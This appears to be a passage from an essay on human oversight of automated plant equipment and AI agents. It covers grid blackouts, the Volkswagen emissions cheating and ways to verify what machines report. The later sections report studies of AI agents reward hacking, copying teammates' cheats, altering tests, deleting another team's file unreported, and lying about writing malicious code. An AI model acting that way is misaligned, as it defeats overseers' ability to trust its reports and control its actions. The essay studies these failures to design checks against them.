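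Airbus now offers an autopilot that follows the advisory while the pilots monitor it. Airbus analysed more than 130,000 A350 and A380 flights and found that crews left the autopilot on in 91 per cent of advisories. The pilots can still take over, but the aircraft's response no longer depends on how fast they react.

### Experiments on monitoring

Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are poor at watching for rare events. Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to spend two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and to report the occasional double step. They missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour.

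Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate an industrial task because people do it unreliably, then ask a person to watch the automation, which people also do unreliably. The same person must take over when the automation fails, usually in the hardest situations and with little recent practice. If designers chose a computer because it decides faster than a person, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them.

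Reliable machines can make it harder for a person to step in soon enough. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people do two flying tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. Participants caught about 82 per cent of the system's failures when its reliability changed during the session, but about 33 per cent when it stayed constant. They did far better when monitoring was their only task, so divided attention seems to have been a large part of the problem.

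A person can work hard at checking and still check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs without producing the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and sometimes they misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success in finding defects varied widely. An operator at the factory could likewise check the alarm list, the pump's current and the level display, and then confidently approve the slowdown. More time would help her only if she used it to look into the tank.

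*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people must supervise agents while they work, because reviewing outputs misses too many errors and nobody can test every sequence of actions beforehand. The argument holds for industrial equipment such as a pump, but it doesn't follow that people can keep up with an agent in real time, and the older experiments give reason to doubt that they can.

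None of these experiments took place in a working plant. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on artificial tasks and indirect measures. There is good evidence that attention fades and confidence is a poor guide, but the percentages may be quite different in a real control room.

### How many machines one person can supervise

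Olsen and Goodrich offered a simple estimate in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). If a machine runs by itself for a time *N* and then needs a person's attention for a time *I*, one person can serve at most

(*N* + *I*) / *I*

machines. Suppose a driverless truck runs for five hours between problems and each problem takes three minutes to resolve. The limit is then 303 / 3, or 101 trucks, close to CiDi's figure of 100. But at that limit the supervisor never has a free moment, and the problems must arrive one at a time.

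In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain gave 42 US Navy personnel 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles to redirect in flight. Performance fell markedly at 16, and the results suggested that people begin to do worse once they are busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. At that limit, one supervisor would be able to oversee about 70 of the trucks.

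Even then, problems that arise at random form a queue. By the standard formula for a single server, if a supervisor is busy 70 per cent of the time, a stopped truck waits an average of seven minutes for her attention. With half as many trucks, the wait falls to about a minute and a half. If heavy rain stops 30 trucks at once, the last one waits almost an hour and a half. A mine can accept these delays because a stopped truck is usually safe, but they would be dangerous with an overheating reactor.

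No comparable figure exists for AI agents that command equipment. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or error, but they don't give a number. They expect the number to depend on the task, with critical work justifying more oversight at a higher cost.

### What people do well

Supporters of human control can accept all this and reply that people are more useful for other tasks than stopping fast failures. People set the limits within which fast machines act, and they bring knowledge of the site to slow decisions, such as how to respond to a grid operator's request. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) includes context, expertise and the ability to handle unexpected events among the benefits of keeping people involved.

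People are also good at restoring service. In December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by opening circuit breakers through the utilities' own control systems. Nobody stopped the attack in time, but staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. A more automated company might have had no crews who knew how to do this.

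### Where approval and supervision fit

The evidence supports human approval for decisions that can wait and are hard to undo, such as draining a tank, widening an agent's limits or restarting a machine after an unexplained stop. The approver also needs some evidence that the machine did not supply. Rohde describes an illustrative AI-supported cyber operation in which people chose the targets and approved each escalation, but saw only summaries of what the system did in between. Approval based on such summaries covers little of what the machine decides.

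Supervision suits processes that take minutes or longer to go wrong, provided that an independent alarm alerts the supervisor and she knows a safe response. When half a minute remains, the TCAS record supports an automatic response that a trained person can override. When only seconds remain, neither approval nor supervision is dependable, and it is better for people to set limits beforehand and have a simple safety system enforce them.

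The most useful missing measurement for AI agents in plants is how often and how quickly supervisors catch faults they do not expect. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) used a "watch mode" in which people could observe, approve or veto an agent's actions, and a plant could set up something similar on its training simulator. The plant could also insert harmless false readings during normal shifts, as airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags.

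If supervisors caught all of 60 planted faults, the plant could be about 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than one in twenty. If they missed one, it would need about 93 trials in total for the same confidence. The faults would have to be rare, because people watch more carefully when they expect something to happen. The plant should time each of the four stages separately and compare the slowest responses, not the average, with the time the equipment allows. If noticing the fault takes longest, adding a sensor may help more than adding a supervisor.

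## Are machines that each follow their rules safe together?

A second sensor or a better-trained supervisor can make one plant safer without helping anyone predict how that plant will affect its neighbours. At the frozen-food factory, every machine stayed within its authority and the tank still ran dry. Regulators and engineers mostly approve machines one at a time, which leaves open whether somebody also needs authority over how the machines interact. Some of the best evidence comes from power grids, which connect thousands of privately owned machines that respond to the same voltage.

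### How high voltage spreads

Too much voltage can damage electrical equipment, so large machines on a grid usually have an overvoltage relay, a device that trips (disconnects) them above a set voltage. Operators control voltage mainly through reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields in equipment without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Long lines that carry little current supply reactive power. The power industry research institute EPRI (2025) attributes high voltages in Spain partly to regional solar power, which leaves the 400-kilovolt lines carrying very little current.

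Operators lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power, and they rely on power stations to absorb some too. A power station that disconnects because of high voltage protects itself, but it also stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises for everything still connected.

### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, a cascade of such trips blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal. Engineers from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout did not reach, led the investigation by a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in more than 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

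Twice in the half-hour before the collapse, power and voltage began to swing. The panel traced the first oscillation to converters, the electronics that connect solar plants to the grid, in one area of southern Spain. The second was a slower swing between distant parts of the European grid. Control-room staff followed an agreed procedure, reconnecting lines and cutting exports to France. The swings stopped, but the lines now carried less current and the voltage rose. Staff had also disconnected some shunt reactors while the voltage was low during the swings. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and the rest had to be switched on manually, which took too long.

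Even the cut in exports had a side effect. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator's own account, explains that when the operator asked for less power, the balancing market chose the cheapest offers to reduce output, which came mainly from solar plants in the south. These plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so when they produced less, as instructed, they also absorbed less, which pushed the voltage up again.

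The table combines the panel's times with the fuller account in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | What happened | Generation lost (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | First oscillation | |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | Second oscillation | |
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce their output | About 500 |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips | 355 |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip | 727 |
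| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants trip in five provinces | 928 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip | |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France trips and the grid collapses | |

Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, work out what the first 500 MW did to the voltage. A plant that produces *P* megawatts at a fixed power factor *f* absorbs

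*Q* = *P* × tan(arccos *f*)

megavars, the unit of reactive power. With *f* at 0.98, *Q* is about a fifth of *P*, so the reduction removed roughly 100 megavars of absorption in less than a minute. The Granada trip then removed another 165 at once. Rooftop solar systems also switched off as the voltage rose. South Australia's network company had used this effect deliberately in 2021, but in Spain nobody had planned it.

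Automatic load shedding started as designed but could not help. It disconnects customers when the grid's frequency falls, which normally means there is too little generation. By then, high voltage had caused a shortage of generation in Spain, and disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage further because the lines carry less current. Power Magazine reports that more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. The panel's simulations showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

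### Early trips and permitted trips

At least ten of the disconnections did not meet the requirements, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*. Some relays had thresholds below the legal limits. Others tripped without the delay that lets a brief spike pass, or measured the voltage somewhere other than the plant's grid connection. At Granada, the 400 kV side was at 417.9 kV just before the trip, below even the stricter European limit of 420 kV. The relay presumably measured a higher voltage on another part of the equipment.

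However, much of what went wrong was within the rules. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, but generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so some plants had no margin between the highest voltage the operator could permit and the voltage at which they could disconnect. The solar plants' fixed ratio was also lawful. EPRI notes that Spain had for years required renewable plants to be able to control voltage but had not used that ability. Several large conventional power stations did miss their reactive power targets, but the rules set no response speed or financial penalty.

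Nobody can divide the lost megawatts neatly into permitted and premature trips, because the panel could not establish the cause of most of the early ones. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's explanation that the owners said they had no fault recordings. The blackout is therefore poor evidence that machines which all obey their rules can bring down a grid. It is better evidence that the margin would have been very thin even if they had all obeyed. If every relay had waited until 435 kV, the first trips might have come later or not at all, but a further rise in voltage could still have started the same cascade with every relay following its rules.

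### Who should set and check the relays

The panel's recommendations leave owners in charge of their relays but give grid operators more responsibility for checking them. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that transmission and local network operators should verify thresholds and time delays at generators and on the transformers and lines that connect them to the grid. This shared equipment should be able to withstand at least as much as the most robust plant it connects. Otherwise, a transformer that disconnects at 425 kV could cut off a solar plant that can withstand 440 kV.

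The panel also wants operators to investigate every unexpected trip during normal operation and compare it with the requirements. One event that might have qualified occurred shortly after 11:00 that same morning, when the voltage rose by about 30 kV at some substations and two railway transformers near Zaragoza disconnected although the grid's voltage was within limits. Red Eléctrica calls this a prelude to what may have happened elsewhere. The hour and a half left before the blackout was too short for a proper review, but routine checks in earlier months might have found relays with the same weakness.

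Other recommendations would make trips less likely. Spain should keep voltage within the European range of 380 to 420 kV, plants should adjust reactive power to the voltage wherever possible, and reactors should switch automatically. Small solar systems should be able to stay connected through brief periods of high voltage. The panel also urges regulators to monitor compliance and use penalties. Its recommendations are voluntary, and it has no mandate to check whether anyone follows them. Red Eléctrica, which denies that it failed, replied that many of the changes were already complete or under way.

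### The data centres that counted to three

An event in Virginia gives a cleaner test, because few rules applied to the machines involved. At about seven in the evening on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line and caused a permanent short circuit. Many faults on overhead lines clear by themselves, so the line's circuit breakers were set to reconnect automatically. Each end of the line made three attempts. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid, reported in its *Incident Review* that this produced six short circuits in 82 seconds, and that the protection cleared each one correctly in less than a tenth of a second.

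During each fault, the voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal. Data centres have backup power for such drops. In the most common designs, batteries take over immediately and return the load to the grid once the voltage recovers. Another design uses a flywheel and a diesel engine, and usually keeps the load off the grid until somebody switches it back.

Many of the data centres also had a control that counted voltage dips. Typically, three dips within a minute made the site switch to backup power and stay there until staff reconnected it by hand. This is a reasonable precaution for one data centre, since repeated dips may be the start of a longer outage. But when the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW left the grid at once. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* reports a total loss of about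 1,500 MW from 60 data centres. Most of that load stayed off the grid for hours.

The equipment's makers controlled some of these settings, the data centres' owners controlled others, and the utility decided how often its line would reconnect. The grid's operators had not anticipated that the settings and the reconnections would interact. In its review, NERC was still asking whether large electricity users should have to register with it. The consequences were mild. The grid's frequency rose slightly, and operators switched off voltage-supporting equipment after the voltage reached 7 per cent above normal.

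### A larger repeat

On 22 July 2026, a conductor pulled loose from its fitting on another 230 kV line in the same region. The line's protection again worked correctly, and about 3,800 MW of load moved to backup power, the largest such loss that the regional grid operator, PJM, has seen. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents the sequence and preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility. About 2,970 MW left first, which raised the voltage, and roughly another 1,100 MW left about a minute later. The stages and the total are separate estimates and do not quite add up. Dominion lost more than a fifth of its load, but customers returned to grid power within 30 minutes.

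The second stage resembles the Spanish cascade. When a data centre disconnects, the current on the lines falls and the voltage rises for the others, some of which then disconnect too. In 2024 the sites had responded in the same way to the same voltage dips, but by 2026 some disconnections were helping to cause others. PJM quotes Emanuel Bernabeu, one of its managers, as saying that the data centres "are disconnecting too early".

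NERC's response has moved from advice towards binding rules. In its 2025 review, NERC advised grid operators to study how much load a fault might disconnect, to require models of how large sites respond, and to agree how quickly those sites may reconnect. NERC (2026) then examined similar behaviour at cryptocurrency mines. Federal energy regulators have ordered NERC to file new standards by 31 December 2026, and in August Wharton reported that it was on schedule.

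The first drafts would make grid companies set connection requirements for data centres and similar sites, and make planners specify what data they need about tripping and recovery. Under separate draft rules, owners and operators would have to register sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kV or more. But this first phase sets no minimum range of voltage through which a site must stay connected, so two years after the first event, NERC still had no standard that would have required those data centres to stay on the grid. NERC's working group published a draft minimum for comment in July, and Wharton expected it to enter a standard in 2027.

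### Cheating among AI agents

Unlike a relay, whose threshold stays the same whatever the relays around it do, an AI agent can change its behaviour after reading other agents' work. Testing one agent alone may therefore be a poor way to predict how it will behave in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. The agents were writing computer programs and had no connection to physical equipment.

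Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests had the wrong expected answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass that test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if, for example, it wrote code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer. In many of the experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, where software had labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. The table gives results from several of the experiments for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model Vaid used most.

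| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| A cheat with no label, with the same warning | 20% |

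In another experiment, Vaid connected 256 agents in a network, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no agent's work carried a label. Cheating by the others rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three more rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than those in the table because cheating neighbours were not randomly assigned. When the network moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

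The results differed greatly between models. One accepted cheat raised the rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. A plant could not rely on buying the better model, because a separate study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did.

These agents broke a rule they had been given, whereas many of the machines in Spain and all or nearly all of those in Virginia followed theirs. The experiments therefore support a narrower point, that a good result for one agent tested alone can be badly misleading. The evidence for this is strong because only the model's surroundings changed between conditions. It is less clear how often this would matter in a plant, because every problem was impossible to pass honestly. That is rare in ordinary work, though the conflicting limits in the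 Trane cooling trials created a similar situation.

Suppose maintenance agents at ten factories share a log, and one of them closes a sensor check by copying yesterday's reading. If the software marks the check as complete, the other agents can copy the shortcut, which appears to be allowed. Vaid recommends running hidden tests before accepting anything. In a factory, a technician's separate reading could serve the same purpose. An honest agent would also need some power to act on what it notices. Vaid describes a case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents reported a cheat to their group but could not stop it.

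### Giving machines different settings

One remedy is to stagger the machines' responses. Suppose a third of the 1,260 MW in Virginia had been set to leave after three dips in a minute, a third after four and a third after five. No minute contained more than four dips, so 420 MW would have left at the third dip, another 420 five seconds later, and the rest would have stayed. Staggering would have been a clear improvement and cost almost nothing.

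Varying the trip thresholds of power stations helps less when each station that disconnects pushes the others closer to tripping. Imagine ten stations, each of which raises the voltage by 1 kV when it trips. If their thresholds are 0.5 kV apart, starting at 436 kV, the first trip raises the voltage to 437 kV, which trips the next two, and soon all ten have tripped. If the thresholds are 2 kV apart, the cascade stops after one station, but the last station needs a threshold of 454 kV, which its equipment might not survive. Spain already had a variety of thresholds, and the most sensitive relays probably helped to start the cascade there. Raising the lowest thresholds would have done more good than adding variety.

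### Testing the whole system

Engineers could also simulate the machines together in advance. Albustami and Taha propose a method that calculates the voltage at every relay in the seconds after each event that might happen next, such as a trip or a fall in solar output. It predicts which relays would trip and searches for the smallest fast change in reactive power that would prevent those trips. On a simulated grid with 2,000 connection points, built to reproduce the mechanism of the Spanish blackout, the method flagged every event that set off further trips within the relays' time window.

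A real operator would need the relays' settings, and Spain's investigators struggled to get records from some owners even after the blackout. When data are missing, the method can mark a plant as uncertain instead of safe. In Spain it might have done this for many plants by 12:22, when the second oscillation ended. Staff would then have had ten minutes to connect more reactors, which could have been enough. A warning at 12:32:57 would have come too late for staff, because only automatic equipment could act in the time left.

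In Virginia, anyone could have predicted the result with little need for a simulation, by comparing the data centres' rule of three dips a minute with the line's reconnection schedule. The utility alone could have prevented most of the loss by waiting just over a minute before the second round of reconnection attempts and again before the third. The line would then have taken longer to return to service after a temporary fault.

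Tests of whole systems cannot cover every case. Twenty machines with three modes each have about 3.5 billion possible combinations of modes, and a software update to any machine may change the results. Engineers have to choose which events to simulate, and before 2024 few would have chosen sixty data centres disconnecting from the grid at the same time.

### A coordinator with power over private equipment

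Someone has to collect the settings and be able to insist on changes. Spain's coordinator, Red Eléctrica, would probably have stopped the cascade, or at least slowed it, if it had made solar plants control the voltage and had switched its reactors automatically. It could order power stations to start, but the gas plant it chose in Andalusia after the oscillations needed an hour and a half. Its own measures against the oscillations also raised the voltage. A coordinator's actions can interact badly with everyone else's, so somebody should test its procedures along with the relays.

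Owners can also fairly object that they buy backup power to protect expensive computers, and that an order to stay connected through poor voltage transfers some of the grid's risk to them. The rules for generators already offer a compromise, which NERC's draft would extend to data centres. Equipment must stay connected through a defined range of disturbances, and outside that range the owner decides. In Virginia, such a rule would have had to cover repeated voltage dips as well as single ones, because each dip alone was short enough for the batteries to handle.

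This authority is much narrower than the power to command each machine, because it covers only the settings that affect other people's equipment, mainly thresholds, delays and the speed of reconnection. Even ordinary chains can lack it. If all 67 of the aggregator's sites stop reducing their power use at exactly six o'clock, 20 MW of demand returns to the grid at once. Staggering the increases over ten minutes would fix this. Only the aggregator knows about all 67 sites, but its contract gives it no say over when a pump speeds up again.

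## Can institutions trust what machines report?

If the aggregator staggered the return of its 67 sites, it would have to rely on the sites' own reports to know whether each had returned on schedule. Direct public monitoring has the same weakness on a larger scale, because the regulator also relies on reported readings. If those readings are false, receiving them every 15 minutes leaves the regulator no better informed than a yearly letter would.

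Reports can be wrong for several reasons. A sensor can be faulty, or staff can tamper with it. A manufacturer can write software that makes a machine behave well only during official tests. An AI agent can misstate what it did. A check that exposes one of these problems may miss another.

### The gauge at Buncefield

Stuck gauges like the one at the frozen-food factory have caused real accidents. On 11 December 2005, a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot, north of London, kept filling while its gauge showed a constant level. A separate switch should have stopped the flow, but it did not work because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in place. More than 250,000 litres of petrol overflowed, and the vapour exploded, injuring 43 people.

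British regulators found that the gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Nobody had tried to deceive anyone. Anyone who compared the flow of petrol into the tank with the gauge's reading could have seen the fault, because a tank cannot take in petrol for hours and stay at the same level. A short program could have made that comparison every minute.

### Tampering at power stations and steel mills

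In 2016 the owner and the manager of a gas-fired power station in Agawam, Massachusetts, agreed to plead guilty to tampering with its emissions monitors and sending false data to environmental regulators. They also admitted giving the regional grid operator false information about when the plant was available to generate. The US Department of Justice put their fines and other payments at about $8.5 million.

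In March 2021, China's environment minister made an unannounced visit to steel mills in Tangshan during a pollution alert. The ministry found that four mills had not cut production as ordered and had falsified records to hide this. Courts later sentenced 47 people to between six and 18 months in prison for faking emissions data.

### The Volkswagen case

Some Volkswagen cars behaved differently during the official American emissions test than on the road. In the test, a car stood on rollers in a laboratory and followed a set pattern of speeds while instruments analysed its exhaust. Volkswagen did not tamper with the instruments, and they worked correctly.

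Volkswagen's software used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect an emissions test. A car being tested on rollers speeds up and slows down but hardly ever turns. When the readings matched a test, the software switched the emissions controls fully on, and at other times it made them less effective. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, cars with 2.0-litre engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, in normal driving. Those with 3.0-litre engines emitted up to nine times the limit.

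In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, found the problem by fitting portable analysers to diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* notes that emissions were high in cars with two different kinds of exhaust treatment, which made a single faulty part an unlikely explanation.

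Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulators found that emissions were still too high. The company admitted the deception only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models unless it gave an explanation. The regulators made the case public on 18 September 2015, about seven years after the first of the cars went on the road. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* describes their notice.

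About 590,000 vehicles in the United States had the software, and Volkswagen put the worldwide total at around 11 million. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. An American court sentenced an engineer, James Liang, to 40 months in prison and a manager, Oliver Schmidt, to seven years. In Germany, Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, received a suspended sentence in 2023. In 2025 another German court convicted four former managers and engineers and gave two of them prison terms. US prosecutors also charged Martin Winterkorn, the former chief executive. He denies wrongdoing, and Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States.

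### Road tests and monitors inside the car

A week after the notice, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for such software. The EU was already developing a road test. Since September 2017, new car models there have had to pass one with portable instruments on board, and since September 2019 the rule has covered nearly all new cars. Software cannot easily detect a test that takes place in ordinary traffic on varying routes.

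Euro 7, the EU's new vehicle emissions standard, began to apply to new models on 29 November 2026. It requires each car to monitor its own exhaust and report the results. Euronews' *New cars to comply with European law regulating tyres and brakes* (2026) emphasises the standard's other rules, on brakes, tyres and batteries.

| Vehicles | New models from | All new vehicles from |
|---|---|---|
| Cars and vans | 29 November 2026 | 29 November 2027 |
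| Cars and vans from small manufacturers | 1 July 2030 | 1 July 2030 |
| Trucks and buses | 28 May 2028 | 28 May 2029 |

The dates for cars and vans come from the European Union's own rules. Those for trucks and buses come from adding the periods listed by IAAF, a British trade body for vehicle parts, to the date the regulation entered into force. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1257* gives that date as May 2024.

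*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1707* (2025) sets out how the emissions monitor in a car or van must work. After each trip, the vehicle estimates the mass of nitrogen oxides it emitted per kilometre. It then gives its emissions controls a status of "normal", "intermediate" or "error". As a design target, the status should be "error" if a proper test would find emissions of at least 2.5 times the limit, which is 200 milligrams per kilometre for a diesel car with a limit of 80. The driver gets a warning, and if she ignores it for too long, the vehicle restricts its own use until somebody repairs it.

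The car also sends data to the manufacturer, which removes anything that identifies the owner and forwards the rest to the authorities once a year. The first submission is due before the end of 2027. A hash function turns a trip's data into a short string of characters, which the recipient can use to check that the data didn't change on the way. The function can also pick trips at random for transmission, which makes it harder to send only trips with favorable data.

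The system is weak because the manufacturer controls almost every step. The car's emissions estimate may come from sensors, from the manufacturer's own model of the engine, or from both, so a company willing to cheat as Volkswagen did could write a monitor that understates emissions. The Euro 7 regulation prohibits devices and strategies that manipulate sensor data, but the EU had already banned software that defeats emissions controls when Volkswagen was selling it there. The duty on national authorities to test the monitors themselves probably matters more, because a car model that reports low emissions but has high emissions on the road would then stand out.

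### AI agents that cheat or misreport

Volkswagen's engineers intended their software to deceive, but an AI agent may produce a false result that nobody intended, because its training rewarded results that passed a check. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, described models that changed the tests or the scoring program to raise their own scores. The equivalent in a plant would be an agent that recalibrates the sensor staff use to judge its work. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks with built-in shortcuts, including skipping the verification step, which maintenance managers will recognise.

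At the start of December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a new comparison of 20 models, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent. At the other end, Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 3.8 Flash, also a Google model, cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, so a buyer learns little from the developer's name alone.

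The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, with an interval from 1.2 to 7.8. The order of the best models is therefore uncertain, but the gap between the best and worst models is too large to be due to chance. In one of Gray Swan's examples, which is close to what a plant should worry about, an agent told to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

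*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model tried to cheat in some runs of computer security tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives rates between 7.8 and 14.1 per cent, over 475 runs for each of five models. When researchers asked about the cheating, the models did not reliably admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. Asking an agent for an account of its work is therefore a poor way for an institution to audit it.

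Sometimes a machine's report is plainly false. Semafor reports that during another AISI test in 2026, a Claude Mythos model wrote malicious code and created fake accounts to persuade a developer to add the code to a project. The model then told people that this had been an innocent mistake.

Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, tested increasingly strict instructions on 22 models. Cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more under some of the instructions than without them. With no such instruction, models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 per cent honestly, so anyone relying on the pass rate would have overestimated the models by more than half.

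Better evidence comes from records that the agent does not write. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. But no agent disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. That is encouraging for plants that keep logs out of an agent's reach, at least with the agents METR studied.

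### From test scores to plant equipment

These rates do not predict what would happen in a factory, because most of the tests involved software or computer security, and their designers often wanted to see what happens when a shortcut is available. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker reports OpenAI's objection that AISI's test conditions do not reflect ordinary use. Results also vary widely between studies. Kouremetis cites a review by NIST, the US standards agency, that found cheating in only 0.3 per cent of the logs from one security benchmark, although NIST warns that its method may have missed some cases.

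*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user complaints about misbehaving agents, 87 of which an AI classifier labelled as reports of faked metrics. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people who had no trouble had no reason to submit one. The complaints suggest that agents fake metrics in ordinary work, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

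A plant has one advantage over a software company because physical work leaves physical traces. If an agent falsely reports that it slowed a pump, the electricity meter will show the discrepancy. False inspection and maintenance records are harder to catch. When an agent marks a sensor check as complete, the plant may have no automatic way to verify this, and perhaps nobody will look at that sensor again for a year.

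Suppose a maintenance agent closes 1,000 checks a month and could take a shortcut on one in 50, or 20 checks. An agent that took the shortcut 0.8 per cent of the time would file a false record about once every six months, while one that took it 62.8 per cent of the time would file about 13 a month. The one-in-50 rate is a guess, and each plant would have to measure its own. Mixing agents may lead to more false records, because Vaid found that cheating can spread from one agent to another.

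### What a signature proves

Engineers and regulators have several ways to check a machine's report, and each works against some kinds of error and not others.

| Remedy | Faulty sensor | Tampering by staff | Software that recognises tests | Agent's false account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed readings | No help | Catches changes made after signing | No help | Stops the agent altering readings |
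| Second sensor with another owner | Catches most faults | Works unless staff can reach both | Works if it measures in normal use | Works for anything it can measure |
| Physical cross-check | Catches large errors | Catches large frauds | Catches large differences in normal use | Catches claims that would leave a trace |
| Surprise inspection | Catches faults present that day | Works if staff cannot undo it in time | Works if inspectors measure in normal use | Works if inspectors repeat the task |

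Signing readings is the cheapest of these methods for new equipment. The factory's electricity meter could sign each reading before the energy agent received it. The agent could still withhold a reading, but it could not alter one unnoticed. If the meter also signed the time and a running count, nobody could resend yesterday's reading as today's.

But a signature proves only where a reading came from, not that it is true. The stuck level sensor could have signed "half full" every minute until the tank ran dry. If an employee pumps clean air into an emissions probe, the monitor's false result will still carry a valid signature. Signatures would not have exposed Volkswagen's cheating either, because the laboratory's readings were genuine.

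### Checking the gas against the fuel

A cross-check uses the fact that some quantities have to agree. Sulphur that goes into a boiler with the coal must come out somewhere, mostly as sulphur dioxide. Take a boiler with no equipment for cleaning its exhaust, which burns 10 tonnes of coal an hour with a sulphur content of 1 per cent. That is 100 kilograms of sulphur. Sulphur dioxide weighs twice as much as the sulphur in it, so complete conversion would give 200 kilograms. About 5 per cent of the sulphur usually stays in the ash, which leaves

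100 × 2 × 0.95 = 190 kilograms an hour.

Suppose the monitor reports 120 kilograms. Before accusing anybody, the regulator should allow for errors in its own estimate. If the weight of the coal is uncertain by 2 per cent and its sulphur content by 10 per cent, the combined uncertainty is √(2² + 10²), or about 10 per cent. The true figure should then be roughly between 171 and 209 kilograms, and 120 is far below that. The regulator now knows where to send an inspector, though not whether the monitor is broken, somebody has tampered with it or the laboratory tested an unusual lump of coal.

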